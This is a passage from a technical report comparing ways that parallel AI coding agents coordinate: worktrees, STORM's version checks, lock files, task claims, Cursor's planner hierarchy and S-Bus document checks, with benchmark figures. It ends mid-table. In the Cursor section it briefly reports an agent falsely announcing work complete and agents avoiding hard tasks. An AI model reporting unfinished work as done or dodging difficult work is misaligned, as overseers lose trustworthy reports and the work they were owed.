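The other change in those conflicts could be a person's work. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) studied pairs of agent pull requests that were open at the same time between December 2024 and July 2025, and merged one pair from each repository. The pairs conflicted 19.8% of the time (119 of 601) when both requests came from the same product, such as OpenAI's Codex, and 41.7% of the time (48 of 115) when they came from different products. Pairs from different products made up only 0.5% of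 all simultaneous pairs. Some of the same-product pairs may have been alternative attempts at one task, which nobody meant to combine.

In about 42% of the reported conflicts, either one agent had deleted a file that the other had changed, or both had created the same file with different contents. Agreeing on line numbers would not have prevented these structural conflicts.

The pair rate shows why merging gets harder as a team grows. If each pair of branches conflicts with probability p, and the pairs are independent, the chance of at least one conflict among n branches is

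1 − (1 − p)^(n(n−1)/2).

With p = 0.198, the chance that at least one pair of branches conflicts is 73% for four branches and 99.8% for eight. Real conflicts cluster in a few busy files, and a manager who divides up the files well can make p much smaller. But going from four branches to eight still raises the number of pairs from 6 to 28.

### CooperBench: two agents, one feature each

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents' code after it has been merged. It has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents implement one feature apiece in the same code. The features are compatible, but in 77% of tasks the reference solutions conflict as text. The agents work in separate containers and can send each other messages. An automatic procedure then merges their patches and runs both features' tests on the result. A comparison run gives both features to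 one agent.

| Results published | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each | Structured team |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026, GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | |
| January 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | |
| May 2026 | 56% | 51% | 61% |
| September 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, 47 tasks | 55% | 28% | 60% |

The May figures come from the benchmark's own site, where CooperBench (2026) compared pairs that shared work through Git with a team that had a leader, a shared task list and a scratchpad. The September figures come from *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system in which agents turn repeated problems into rules that the software then enforces. The system passed 28 of the 47 tasks, against 26 for a single agent and 13 for an ordinary pair. Its two-task lead over the single agent could easily be chance, but its 15-task lead over the pair is less likely to be.

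Du and colleagues also ran Relic on the whole benchmark and reported 371 passes out of 469, after excluding 183 pairs, more than a quarter of the benchmark, as broken. If no system can pass those pairs, GPT-5's true pass rates would be 67% alone and 39% in pairs, instead of 48% and 28%. GPT-5 would still do about 40% worse in pairs than alone.

In the version of their paper presented at the conference COLM in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that human pairs solved nine out of ten tasks, while agents solved three in ten under the same constraints. This suggests that splitting the work is not itself the problem. Even on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone, the best models failed about half the time as a pair.

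Messages helped the agents avoid textual conflicts but had no clear effect on whether the merged code passed the tests. With GPT-5, the share of plain merges that passed rose from 14% without messages to 20% with them. Once the procedure had also tried keeping both sides of each conflict, and then using a small model trained to resolve trivial conflicts, the pass rate was 28% with or without messages. In one case study, two agents successfully divided up the lines of a file but failed because they never discussed what parameter values their code should use.

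CooperBench is a harsher test of isolation than CAID, because its agents never see the merged code or get a chance to repair it. In CAID, an engineer whose commit causes a merge conflict can read the other engineer's work and fix its own. The CooperBench results are therefore stronger evidence against merging once at the end without repairs than against worktrees themselves.

### A conflict that merges cleanly

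Suppose `retry.py` contains a function `wait(delay)` that pauses for `delay` seconds. Agent B changes the unit to milliseconds and updates every existing call. Meanwhile agent A, which has read the old `retry.py`, adds `wait(30)` to `upload.py` so that a failed upload pauses for 30 seconds before trying again. In the combined code, a failed upload pauses for only 30 milliseconds and floods the server with requests.

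| Check | What happens |
|---|---|
| Git merges the two branches as text | passes, because the agents edited different files |
| The store compares the version of `upload.py` only | passes, because nobody else changed that file |
| A type checker examines the merged code | passes, because 30 is a valid number in either unit |
| Each agent runs its tests on its own branch | passes, because each branch is consistent |
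| A test on the merged code measures the pause before the second upload | fails and reveals the error |
| The store compares the versions of every file A has read | refuses A's write, because `retry.py` has changed |

Some tests of the merged code would miss the problem. If A's test replaces `wait` with a stand-in and only checks that the upload code passes it 30, the test still succeeds. A test catches the problem only if it runs the real function and someone thought to measure the pause.

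Many semantic conflicts are easier to catch. The renamed function from the start of the report causes an import error as soon as any test loads the file. Xu and colleagues describe one agent adding a required argument to a function while another adds a call without it. A compiler or type checker rejects the combination, so they call it a build conflict and use "semantic" only for errors that survive compilation.

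The tests have to run on the exact code that will enter the main branch. If A's and B's branches each pass when merged separately with the current main branch, the combination of all three is still untested. The safe procedure is to merge A, test the result and accept it, then merge B into the new main branch and test again. If the main branch changes during a test, the result is out of date and the test has to be repeated, as with any version check. With eight branches and a ten-minute test suite, the last one waits 80 minutes. Testing several branches together shortens the queue, but if the tests fail, someone has to find out which branch caused the failure.

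In CAID, two branches can merge as text and still break each other's code. Engineers run their tests before they submit, and on Commit0 the manager is instructed not to run tests itself during the task, so the break can go unnoticed until another engineer takes the new main branch and runs a test that fails. In a trial on eight libraries, having the manager review the code in every round raised the pass rate from 55.1% to 60.2%, but the run took about 64% longer.

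Rules about merging also work better if software enforces them. One of Relic's rules requires an author and a reviewer to check interface changes against a written specification and current test results. When Du and colleagues gave new agents rules from earlier projects as text, the agents' average score for correct behaviour rose from 25.4% to 34.6%. Enforcing the same rules in software raised it to 41.2%.

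### STORM: refuse a write if anything its author read has changed

STORM keeps all the engineers in one directory. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, built it around the file editor that the engineers use. Every file has a version counter that rises by one with each accepted write. When an agent reads a file, the editor returns the text with its version number, and STORM adds both the file's name and that number to the agent's read snapshot. An agent a may write only if

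v_observed(g) = v_current(g) for every file g in a's read snapshot.

A version check at every write is the validation step of optimistic concurrency control, applied to each write instead of once at the end of the task. A direct conflict occurs when the target file has changed since the snapshot, and a stale dependency occurs when another file in the snapshot has changed.

In the example of the changed unit, STORM would act as follows.

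| Step | Event | `retry.py` | `upload.py` | A's read snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads both files | 4 | 7 | `retry.py` 4, `upload.py` 7 |
| 2 | B changes the unit to milliseconds | 5 | 7 | `retry.py` 4, `upload.py` 7 |
| 3 | A submits `upload.py` with `wait(30)`, and STORM refuses it | 5 | 7 | `retry.py` 4, `upload.py` 7 |
| 4 | A reads `retry.py` again | 5 | 7 | `retry.py` 5, `upload.py` 7 |
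| 5 | A submits `wait(30000)`, and STORM accepts it | 5 | 8 | `retry.py` 5, `upload.py` 8 |

The refusal in step 3 comes with the current text of `upload.py` and a note that `retry.py` has gone from version 4 to version 5. If `upload.py` itself had changed, A would also get a line-by-line comparison with the version it last read. A keeps its context, so it can correct one number without starting the task over.

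STORM cannot detect whether A has understood the change. If A rereads `retry.py` and resubmits `wait(30)` anyway, every version matches and STORM accepts the write.

Two agents could keep invalidating each other's work. Suppose A and B are both editing `upload.py`. B writes while A is still generating, so STORM refuses A's write. B writes again while A is revising, and A's second attempt fails too. To prevent this, STORM gives the refused agent a short reservation on the target file, during which the others have to wait. This small lease can safely expire early because the version check still protects the file. But it covers only the target file, so in the table, B could change `retry.py` again between steps 4 and 5, and STORM would have to refuse A a second time.

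The check also depends on the order of events and on which reads STORM has recorded. If A had written `upload.py` first, STORM would reject B's change to `retry.py` only if B had opened `upload.py` in the editor. STORM does not record what B finds with a search command in the terminal, a problem that also arises with shared documents. The rule also does not make whole tasks serializable, since other agents can read and build on an unfinished task.

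The engineers also leave a short comment above each block they add or change, giving their name and the block's purpose. They have instructions to keep each other's comments. An agent that opens the file therefore sees what the other agent was trying to do as well as the code itself.

### Results on the same libraries

Liu and colleagues tested STORM on Commit0-Lite with four engineers and on PaperBench with two, and ran their own comparison with worktrees.

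| Benchmark and model | One agent | Shared directory, instructions only | Worktrees | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0-Lite, Sonnet 4.5 (Geng and Neubig) | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 | |
| Commit0-Lite, Sonnet 4.6 (Liu and colleagues) | 66.4 | 65.4 | 63.8 | 82.5 |
| PaperBench, Sonnet 4.5 (Geng and Neubig) | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 | |
| PaperBench, Sonnet 4.6 (Liu and colleagues) | 68.7 | | 72.7 | 74.1 |

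STORM leads worktrees by a wide margin on Commit0-Lite but by only 1.4 points on PaperBench. It scored lower than worktrees on some PaperBench papers, including one where it scored 72.8 and worktrees scored 98.2. Liu and colleagues suggest that worktrees do well when tasks divide neatly into separate files.

The Commit0-Lite scores in the table count every library equally. Liu and colleagues also report a weighted score, the share of all tests passed, which depends mostly on a few libraries with thousands of tests. With Sonnet 4.6, that score was 46.2 for STORM, 24.6 for worktrees and 20.7 for a single agent.

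The choice of score matters for the other two models.

| Model on Commit0-Lite | Score | One agent | Worktrees | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | unweighted | 75.3 | 57.4 | 70.5 |
| | weighted | 34.0 | 16.7 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | unweighted | 65.2 | 44.0 | 63.2 |
| | weighted | 26.8 | 18.5 | 32.3 |

On the unweighted score, STORM trails a single agent with both models. Much of its weighted lead with Qwen comes from one large library, babel, where STORM passed 74.2% of tests and the single agent passed 3.6%. The single agent did far better on some other libraries, such as imapclient, where it passed every test and STORM passed 44.6%. On jinja, the Qwen results for worktrees and STORM are identical, including the cost and the number of seconds. One may be a copying error, which would make STORM's Qwen scores less certain.

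The costs for the 16 libraries add up to about $66 for one Sonnet 4.6 agent, $212 for worktrees and $292 for STORM. The running times were roughly 6.5, 8.6 and 13 hours, respectively. Liu and colleagues call STORM more cost-efficient than worktrees because it costs $6.3 per weighted point, compared with $8.6 for worktrees. But worktrees cost slightly less per unweighted point, at about $3.3 compared with $3.5 for STORM, and a single agent costs about $1.

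Unlike CAID, STORM kept improving as the team grew. Raising the limit from two engineers to eight increased the unweighted score from 71.3 to 87.1 and the weighted score from 38.2 to 69.7, while the cost rose from $199 to $429. The total running time stayed at about 13 hours. With a limit of eight, the manager used 6.4 engineers on average and assigned only two to the simplest libraries.

### How much of the gain comes from the version check

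STORM differs from the worktree system in its comments about intent as well as its version check. Without the comments, its unweighted score fell from 82.5 to 70.9 and its weighted score from 46.2 to 26.6, which removed more than half of its unweighted lead over worktrees and almost all of its weighted lead.

The fairest test of the check itself compares this version with the shared directory that relied on instructions. In that comparison, the check adds 5.5 unweighted points and 2.6 weighted points. The gain is modest, and it is uncertain given how much results on one library can vary between runs.

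Liu and colleagues' case study of jinja supports the same conclusion. With worktrees, the engineers discovered at the merge that their tasks all depended on `utils.py`, and one of them had to redo its work. In the STORM run, the manager put `utils.py` and a related file in one assignment and scheduled the tasks that needed them for later. STORM rejected no writes in that group of tasks. The manager's planning prevented the conflict, and a manager could plan the same way for engineers in worktrees.

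A write can be wrong even when it relies only on current files, and the version check does not catch such errors. In the failed runs, most failing tests involved wrong behaviour, missing functions or mismatched types, often after STORM had correctly accepted every write. In nearly all of these runs, engineers had changed files outside their assignments, or several tasks had made accepted changes to one file.

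### Why the studies disagree about worktrees

On Commit0-Lite, Geng and Neubig found that worktrees scored 6.0 points higher than a single agent, while Liu and colleagues found that they scored 2.6 points lower. Both groups found that worktrees helped on PaperBench, by 6.1 and 4.0 points, so their results conflict only on Commit0-Lite.

Two libraries account for the reversal. With Sonnet 4.6, the worktree team passed 0.3% of the tests for chardet and 5.8% of those for pyjwt, while the single agent passed 99.7% and 100%. Without these two, the worktree average would be 72.5 and the single agent's 61.7. One broken import can make nearly every test in a library fail, so a single bad merge may be enough to cause scores this low. Merging late carries this risk, but it makes the average depend heavily on a few failures.

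The merging procedures differ too. CAID merges each engineer's work when it is ready and sends a conflict back to the engineer who caused it. Liu and colleagues describe a worktree setup in which the manager merges the engineers' branches after the work is complete and can reassign failed tasks in a second round. An engineer who learns of a conflict late has more code to revise and fewer steps left. The single agent's score also rose from 53.1 to 66.4 between the two model versions, which left less room for a team to improve on it.

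The task type probably explains why soft isolation did so badly on PaperBench in the CAID study. Commit0-Lite gives the agents an existing set of files with gaps to fill, so a manager can assign whole files and expect engineers to stay in them. A research paper has no such layout, so engineers create the files as they go, and they can't easily avoid each other's files when nobody has decided what those files will be. On Commit0-Lite, worktrees scored 3.0 points above soft isolation in one study and 1.6 below it in the other. Neither result shows that separate directories matter much once a manager has assigned separate files.

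### The price of refusing early

With a version check at every write, an agent finds out sooner that it is relying on something outdated. In the earlier example, 50 files each change once in ten hours on average. If an engineer has read them all, works for an hour and writes every five minutes, and one change in ten affects its work, it would spend an average of about 13 minutes of that hour building on an outdated fact when working in a worktree, compared with little more than a minute when every write is checked.

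But the check would refuse about four writes in that hour, mostly over changes that don't matter. It saves time overall if the agent can handle each refusal in under about three minutes. The agent can probably do that if it only has to reread one file, but probably not if it rethinks its whole plan.

STORM tracks whole files, so it also rejects writes when two agents edit different functions in the same file, and a shared file such as `__init__.py` becomes a bottleneck. Tracking smaller units would reduce this, but Liu and colleagues note that line positions shift with every edit.

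A shared directory also makes test failures harder to trace, because each engineer's tests run on everyone's unfinished code. STORM's engineers are instructed to report failures in other people's functions and not fix them, so they have to work out whose failure it is. In a worktree, when a test starts failing between merges, the cause is almost always the engineer's own change.

The check also protects only writes made through the editor, so an agent that changes a file with `sed` or a Python script in the terminal bypasses it. STORM can detect such a change afterwards but can't block it, and it doesn't coordinate commands such as two code formatters running over the same files. An administrator could prevent these writes only by making the directory read-only for the terminal, which would also stop many tests and build tools from running. In a separate worktree, a `sed` command changes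 only the engineer's own copy unless the command names a path outside that copy.

Teams that already use worktrees can get much of the benefit of early checks by merging small changes often and testing each merged result. The tests would then usually catch the renamed function and the missing argument within minutes. There may be no test for the changed unit, but a record of which files each engineer had read could still warn A that `retry.py` had changed, even though every test passed.

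## Lock files and task claims in large groups of coding agents

A version check finds a conflict only after an agent has used compute to produce its change. Agents can prevent many conflicts by dividing up the work first, but the record of who is doing what then becomes shared state too. In early 2026, two developers described how large groups of agents handled this. Both wrote about their own systems, and neither compared designs under equal conditions, so their accounts are good evidence that certain failures occur but weaker evidence about what fixed them.

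### One file with one lock

Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes experiments at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. All the agents had equal status. Each one read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock on the file was meant to stop two agents from claiming the same task.

The agents had to take and release the lock themselves, and they often got it wrong. The errors in the first column below come from Lin, and the other columns follow from how locks work.

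| What agents did | Likely effect | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Held the lock too long | the others wait | software that takes the lock only for the moment of the write |
| Crashed or forgot to release the lock | nobody else can claim a task | a lease |
| Tried to take a lock they already held | an agent may wait for itself | a lock that recognises its holder |
| Updated the file without the lock | another agent's claim may disappear | a store that rejects writes from agents without the lock |

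Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. Lin's longer follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, gives their combined output as that of one to three agents.

A short calculation shows how badly the agents must have used the lock. Suppose an agent holds it for time h per task and works without it for time w. A lone agent finishes a task every w + h, and a group can finish at most one every h, because only one agent can hold the lock at a time. The group is therefore worth at most

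(w + h) / h

agents. If waiting for the lock explains the whole slowdown, a value of two or three means that agents held it for a third to a half of each task. With ten-minute tasks and a lock held for one second, the limit would be 600 agents. The lock became a bottleneck because agents kept it while they were generating text.

Lin reports that more prompting did not help and that the agents rarely used a tool that let them wait for another agent's work. All the remedies in the table would have software control the lock. Lin's team instead replaced the lock with optimistic concurrency control, so no agent could block the others by crashing or forgetting to release it.

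Lin calls the version check simpler and more robust, but it exposed another problem. The agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and work went on for long periods without progress. A version check cannot detect this, because every write is valid. It may even encourage small changes, since they are less likely to collide with another agent's and take less time to redo. Cursor stopped giving the agents equal status because none of them was responsible for the project as a whole.

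### Planners and workers

Cursor's first design with separate roles had a planner, an executor that handed out tasks, workers, and a judge that decided whether to run another round. Each round had to wait for its slowest worker. The next version merged planning into the executor, which then had too many jobs. It slept at random, stopped running agents, and announced that the work was complete when it wasn't.

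In the final design that Lin describes, a root planner owns the whole project and writes no code. It creates tasks and can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can do the same. Each worker takes one task, works in its own copy of the repository and, when finished, sends a single report to the planner that requested the task. Workers do not communicate with each other.

This removes most of the need for agents to operate locks, because workers no longer edit a common status file and each part of the plan has one owner. Something still has to prevent two workers from picking up the same task, but ordinary software can do that in a fraction of a second.

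Lin reports that the agents worked on a web browser for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Hundreds of workers pushed to the same branch "with minimal conflicts", and the system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. In an interview with the software developer Simon Willison, Lin gave larger figures of about 2,000 simultaneous agents and, he believed, thousands of commits an hour.

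The branch was still shared state, and the team tried to protect it with an integrator, an agent that checked and merged everyone's work. A single integrator became a bottleneck for hundreds of workers, so the team removed it. They also stopped requiring every commit to be fully correct. Under the old requirement, one small error could halt the whole system, because many agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. Lin accepts a small, steady error rate and occasional overlapping edits, and suggests a separate branch that an agent periodically cleans up for release. With this approach, workers may build on temporarily broken code.

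A hierarchy also doesn't stop planners from duplicating each other's work. Cursor reported in July 2026 that a newer system reached about 1,000 commits a second on version-control software Cursor had built for the purpose. It also observed "split-brain design", in which two planners unknowingly built the same thing in different places. This is a looser meaning of split brain than the one used so far, since neither planner claimed to be the only one in charge. The Decoder explains that planners that knew of each other could still block one another with competing edits. Cursor had planners record decisions in shared design documents, and code that depended on a decision included a reference to it that the compiler checked.

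Cursor then ran the old and new systems on one task with the same model. *Cursor Agent Swarms* summarises the results:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 68,000 | 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | over 70,000 | under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Lines in the finished engine | 64,305 | 9,908 |

The old system had more than one conflict per commit, which is hard to reconcile with "minimal conflicts", although the browser was a different task. The new system had somewhat less than one per commit, so most of the fall in conflicts came from making far fewer commits, and the rate per commit may have changed little. Several parts of the system changed at once, so the comparison can't show how much the design documents contributed.

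### One claim file per task

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an Anthropic project in which sixteen agents wrote a C compiler in Rust without a planner. They produced about 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel for three types of processor, but the code it generates is slower than the code GCC produces with all optimisations off. According to a note in Anthropic's repository for the project, *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, nobody has validated the code for correctness.

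Each agent worked in its own container with its own clone of a shared repository. It claimed a task by adding a text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a folder called `current_tasks`. When it finished, it merged the other agents' changes, pushed its own and removed the file. A shell loop then started a new session in a fresh container.

Carlini writes that when two agents try to claim the same task, Git's synchronisation forces the second to choose another. A simplified script from UT Austin, which pulls before each push, shows how this can work.

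| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Claim in the shared repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | commits a claim file in its clone | commits a claim file with the same name | none |
| 2 | pulls, sees no other claim | pulls, sees no other claim | none |
| 3 | pushes | | A's |
| 4 | | pushes; Git refuses, because the branch has moved | A's |
| 5 | | pulls; Git reports that both added this file | A's |
| 6 | | drops its claim and picks another task | A's |

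Steps 3 and 4 decide which agent gets the task, because an ordinary push checks the branch's version. The pull in step 2 is helpful but doesn't settle the claim.

The conflict in step 5 appears only if the two files have different contents. If both agents write just "claimed", Git treats the files as the same addition and merges them without a conflict. B's next push succeeds, and both agents start the task. UT Austin's script avoids this by writing the agent's name into the file.

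B also has to interpret the conflict correctly. A refused push does not mean that the task is taken, because any push by any agent moves the branch. Agents in this project routinely resolved merge conflicts. An agent that resolved this conflict by keeping its own version of the file would take over A's claim, and Git would accept the result. A script that makes the claim before the model starts would be safer.

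### What a removed claim leaves out

A claim file shows that an agent is working on a task. Once the file is removed, the folder looks the same as if nobody had started. Suppose agent B chooses a task from an old clone while agent A is finishing it. A pushes its work and removes the claim. B then adds its own claim, pulls without a conflict, pushes successfully, and begins a task that is already complete.

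Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, measured this effect with simple programs in place of language models. The programs picked abstract tasks from a common pool. In one condition they had no coordination, in another they took an exclusive lease on each task, and in a third they also checked a shared record of finished tasks. These are the results with 32 programs:

| | Completions that repeated a finished task | Conflicting edits | Different tasks finished per round |
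|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
| Leases only | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
| Leases and a record of finished tasks | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

Leases alone removed most of the conflicting edits but little of the repeated work. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic offers a controlled comparison like this one, but the percentages depend on how Sarkar set up the pool. The programs did not look at any code, whereas a real agent might notice that a feature already exists. Sarkar also built grite, the coordination tool in the test.

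The compiler project had a partial record of finished work in its tests and progress files, since an agent has no reason to work on a test that already passes. UT Austin's slides suggest a more direct record for agents on one machine. An agent claims a task by creating a directory, then moves that directory to a folder called `done` when it finishes. But the short script on the slide never checks `done`, so a second agent could claim a finished task. An agent should check `done` after claiming a task, because another agent could finish the task between an earlier check and the claim.

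### What happens to an abandoned claim

A claim file is part of the shared repository, so it remains after the container of the agent that wrote it is gone. If an agent stops before removing its claim, every other agent that respects the file will skip the task. The next session in the loop starts with no memory of the previous one, so it has no reason to treat the claim as its own.

Carlini describes no expiry time and no procedure for clearing such files. He mentions an agent that accidentally killed every `bash` process in its container, including the loop that ran it. Any claim it held would have stayed in the repository until an agent or a person deleted it. A clean-up step inside the loop would not have run after the loop was killed.

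The usual solution is a lease. Leases are safer for task claims than for file locks because each agent has its own clone, so a lease that expires early mostly results in duplicate inference. The lease would have to be long, or the harness would have to renew it, because the average session lasted about 2.7 hours if all sixteen agents ran without a break for two weeks.

While many tasks are waiting, one abandoned claim does little harm. It does much more if other tasks depend on the one it blocks.

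### Sixteen agents on one bug

Task claims worked well while the project had hundreds of independent failing tests, because each agent could choose a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program, such as SQLite or Redis.

Because the Linux kernel was a single large task, every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' changes. Carlini writes that having sixteen agents didn't help.

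Stricter claims would not have solved this, since claims only divide up existing tasks. If one agent had claimed the bug and the others had respected that, fifteen agents would have had nothing to do, because the next bug would not appear until the first was fixed. Agents could also have claimed the same bug under several names if they described it differently.

Carlini used GCC to divide the debugging among the agents. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, which he trusted, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the selected files were not the problem. If it failed, the program could recompile some of them with GCC and test again until it had narrowed down the cause. Each agent had a different selection, so they found different bugs.

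Suppose that 40 kernel files trigger errors in the compiler and each agent gets a random 5% of all files. Each agent then has about two of the 40 on average, and the chance that two given agents have one in common is about 10%. Sixteen agents form 120 pairs, so about 11 pairs would share a bad file, whereas all 120 were working on the same bug before the change. Claims then become useful again, because an agent that finds a bug taken can move on to another.

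The method misses errors that occur only when two particular files are both compiled with the new compiler, so Carlini had to search for such pairs separately at the end. It also divides the failing kernel files among agents without dividing the compiler code they edit. If one faulty function in the compiler made two kernel files fail, two agents would repair that function at the same time.

Some jobs already consist of separate tasks. For example, Cursor later had a planner distribute 235 problems in speeding up GPU programs, and the system solved them all in one run.

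### A claim on a task is not a lock on its files

In Carlini's example, one agent claims the parsing of `if` statements and another claims code generation for function definitions. Each claim is exclusive, but both agents can edit the file that defines the compiler's internal representation of a program without violating either claim. A claim reserves only the name of a task, not any files, and an agent often finds out which files it needs only after it has started.

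UT Austin gives a test for whether two tasks can safely run at the same time. Let R be the set of files a task reads and W the set it writes. Tasks A and B are independent only if

W_A ∩ (R_B ∪ W_B) = ∅ and W_B ∩ (R_A ∪ W_A) = ∅.

In one example from the slides, task A writes `src/api.py`, and task B reads that file and writes `tests/api.py`. The tasks have different names and write different files, but they fail the test because B depends on a file that A is changing. Even tasks that pass can conflict if both rely on an assumption that is still changing.

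In the compiler project, overlapping edits caused frequent merge conflicts. Because the agents worked in separate clones, these conflicts normally came up at a merge, where an agent could deal with them. Near the end, new features also kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added automatic tests to keep new commits from doing this. Cursor instead stopped requiring commits to be correct, and the difference is probably due to the rate of commits. The compiler's repository shows 3,982 commits, which would be one every five minutes over two weeks. At Cursor's peak of 1,000 an hour, a commit arrived every 3.6 seconds, too fast to test each one before accepting the next.

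Claude Code now has a built-in version of task claims. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, agent teams are experimental and off by default. A lead session creates a shared list in which each task is pending, in progress or completed. The lead can assign tasks, or a teammate that has finished one can claim the next. No teammate can claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete. File locking prevents two teammates from claiming the same task at once, and unlike Cursor's first agents, the teammates don't have to manage the lock themselves.

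The task list records finished tasks, which the claim files did not, but only if teammates update it. Anthropic warns that they sometimes fail to mark a task as completed, which blocks the tasks that depend on it. The user then has to check whether the work is done and correct the status, or have the lead remind the teammate. The status can also be wrong after a session is resumed. The session keeps its task list but not the teammates that ran inside the lead's terminal, so a task can be listed as in progress when no teammate is working on it.

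The locking covers task claims, not the code. The same documentation warns that two teammates editing the same file leads to overwrites, and advises users to give each teammate different files. It recommends a single session or subagents for work on the same file.

Giving every file one owner does not solve the whole problem either. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026), a benchmark study that also introduces a system called Co-Coder, tested a set-up that generated separate files in parallel. On one benchmark, this set-up cost 60% more than a single agent working in sequence and raised the pass rate by only 3.2%, because files written at the same time often disagreed about the types of data they exchanged. Claude Code's agent teams were the fastest and cheapest option on that benchmark, but their pass rate of 16.3% was the lowest, below that of the single agent. Their low cost suggests that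 they may also have done less work, so poor coordination is not the only possible cause of the low pass rate.

Co-Coder assigns tightly connected files to the same agent and lets work on each group start once the files it needs are ready. In its developers' own tests, it raised the pass rate and reduced both time and cost. However, if a project's files all depend on each other, there is little work to divide among agents.

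## Agents writing to a shared store of notes and documents

Agents also share requirements, design decisions, plans and summaries of what they have found. No compiler or test suite checks such notes, so an outdated or contradictory one can go unnoticed for longer than a broken import. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes a server for shared documents that detects stale reads without help from the agents. The paper is a single-author preprint, and language models did most of the grading of output quality. The counts of stale reads are more reliable than these grades because they come from the server itself.

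### A schema that changes during the work

In Khan's example, four agents fix a bug in the web framework Django. Each owns one document, and they all read `db_schema`, a description of the database.

| Step | Event | Schema | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the migration agent and the test agent read the schema | 3, PostgreSQL | | |
| 2 | the compiler agent switches the schema to SQLite | 4, SQLite | | |
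| 3 | the migration agent submits a migration for PostgreSQL | 4, SQLite | accepted | refused |
| 4 | the test agent submits tests for PostgreSQL | 4, SQLite | accepted | refused |
| 5 | both reread the schema and redo their work | 4, SQLite | does not happen | accepted |

Without the check, the migration and the tests match each other but describe the wrong database. As with the renamed function, checking only the version of the document being written would not help.

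In S-Bus, agents fetch documents over HTTP, and the server keeps a log for each agent. Before returning a document, it adds the document's name and version to that agent's log. When an agent submits a new version of its own document, the server briefly locks the store and applies nearly the same rule as STORM. It accepts the write only if the agent started from the current version of that document and no other document in the agent's log has changed since the agent read it. STORM covers only reads and writes that go through its own editor, whereas S-Bus works with ordinary web requests, so developers don't have to change the agents.

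When Khan ran four agents on the Django bug, no conflicts arose in 60 attempts to commit, so the schema change is an illustration. In the main test, four agents designed a data pipeline, each writing one part of the design and reading all four. Over 80 trials in eight subject areas, 590 of 639 accepted commits relied on an outdated view of another agent's document when the check was off, compared with 0 of 638 when it was on.

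The zero with the check mostly confirms that the program works, because the check refuses exactly the commits that the counter counts. The 92% rate without the check depends heavily on the set-up, in which four agents kept rewriting documents that the others needed. The rate was between 90% and 94% in every subject area. Khan did not measure whether any of the 590 commits led to a worse design. The check also made the server refuse nearly half of all attempts, with about 15 refusals and 16 accepted commits per trial.

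In Khan's tests, two ordinary databases, PostgreSQL in serializable mode and Redis, also allowed no stale commits once adapters passed them the agents' reads. Khan therefore presents the advantage of S-Bus as convenience.

### Reads the server cannot see

The server can log only what agents request from it. An agent that fetches a document at step 5 and needs it again at step 12 usually reuses the text still in its context. In Khan's main workload, a set of coding tasks, only 26.1% of the documents that agents referred to in a step had been fetched in that step. The share ranged from 16% to 49% across tasks. Khan's software searched the agents' output for document names, so it counted passing mentions and missed uses that didn't name the document.

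To cover the rest, the server keeps each agent's log entries for the whole session. The entry from step 5 still holds the version the agent read, so the check at step 12 can detect a later change. In a second experiment, the log contained 99.8% of the documents that agents reported using, with 44.3% fetched in the same step and 55.5% in earlier ones.

The 99.8% figure is inflated because it relies on the agents' own reports, which included many documents they did not need. In a sample of 400 cases, a language model judged 32% of the reported uses unfounded, and a human annotator judged 49% unfounded. Khan concludes that the log covers less than 70% of the reads that mattered.

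Over-reporting doesn't quite prove that the log misses important reads. Suppose agents report 1,000 uses, of which 681 are real and 998 are in the log. Even if both missing entries are real, the log still contains 679 of the 681. Over-reporting does show that many entries are irrelevant, and a change to any document listed in those entries causes a needless refusal. The log is most likely to miss reads that agents relied on but didn't report, and Khan has no count of these.

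An agent that takes over another agent's plan can act on outdated information. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) gives the example of a planner that writes a shipping plan based on version 3 of a requirement. A customer then cancels, which creates version 4, but nobody updates the plan. A second agent fetches the latest plan and the latest requirement, follows the plan and ships the cancelled order. The second agent's log contains only current versions, because only the planner read version 3.

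Chen and colleagues tested S-Bus's check on this problem. The check caught all 30 changes when one session both planned and acted, but none of 30 when a second agent inherited the plan. When the researchers supplied the versions the planner had read, the check again caught all 30.

PlanFence stores links to the versions of the inputs a plan used and compares them with the current versions before any protected action. In its developers' 30 live runs with one change after planning, PlanFence replanned and completed every task correctly. However, the application has to record the links, and PlanFence misses changes to any input that wasn't recorded. It also allows only one new plan before it blocks the action. In a simulation with a two-second planning delay and two relevant changes per second, it blocked the action in all 30 trials.

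### Correcting what is already in the context

A refused write leaves the old text in the agent's context, where it can still influence the next attempt. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, measured how well models recover from this. Agents answered questions using a folder of documents in which the researchers had altered some facts. As soon as an agent read an altered passage, the test restored the original. These are the numbers of correct answers out of 40:

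| Help the agent received | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20 | 15 | 24 |
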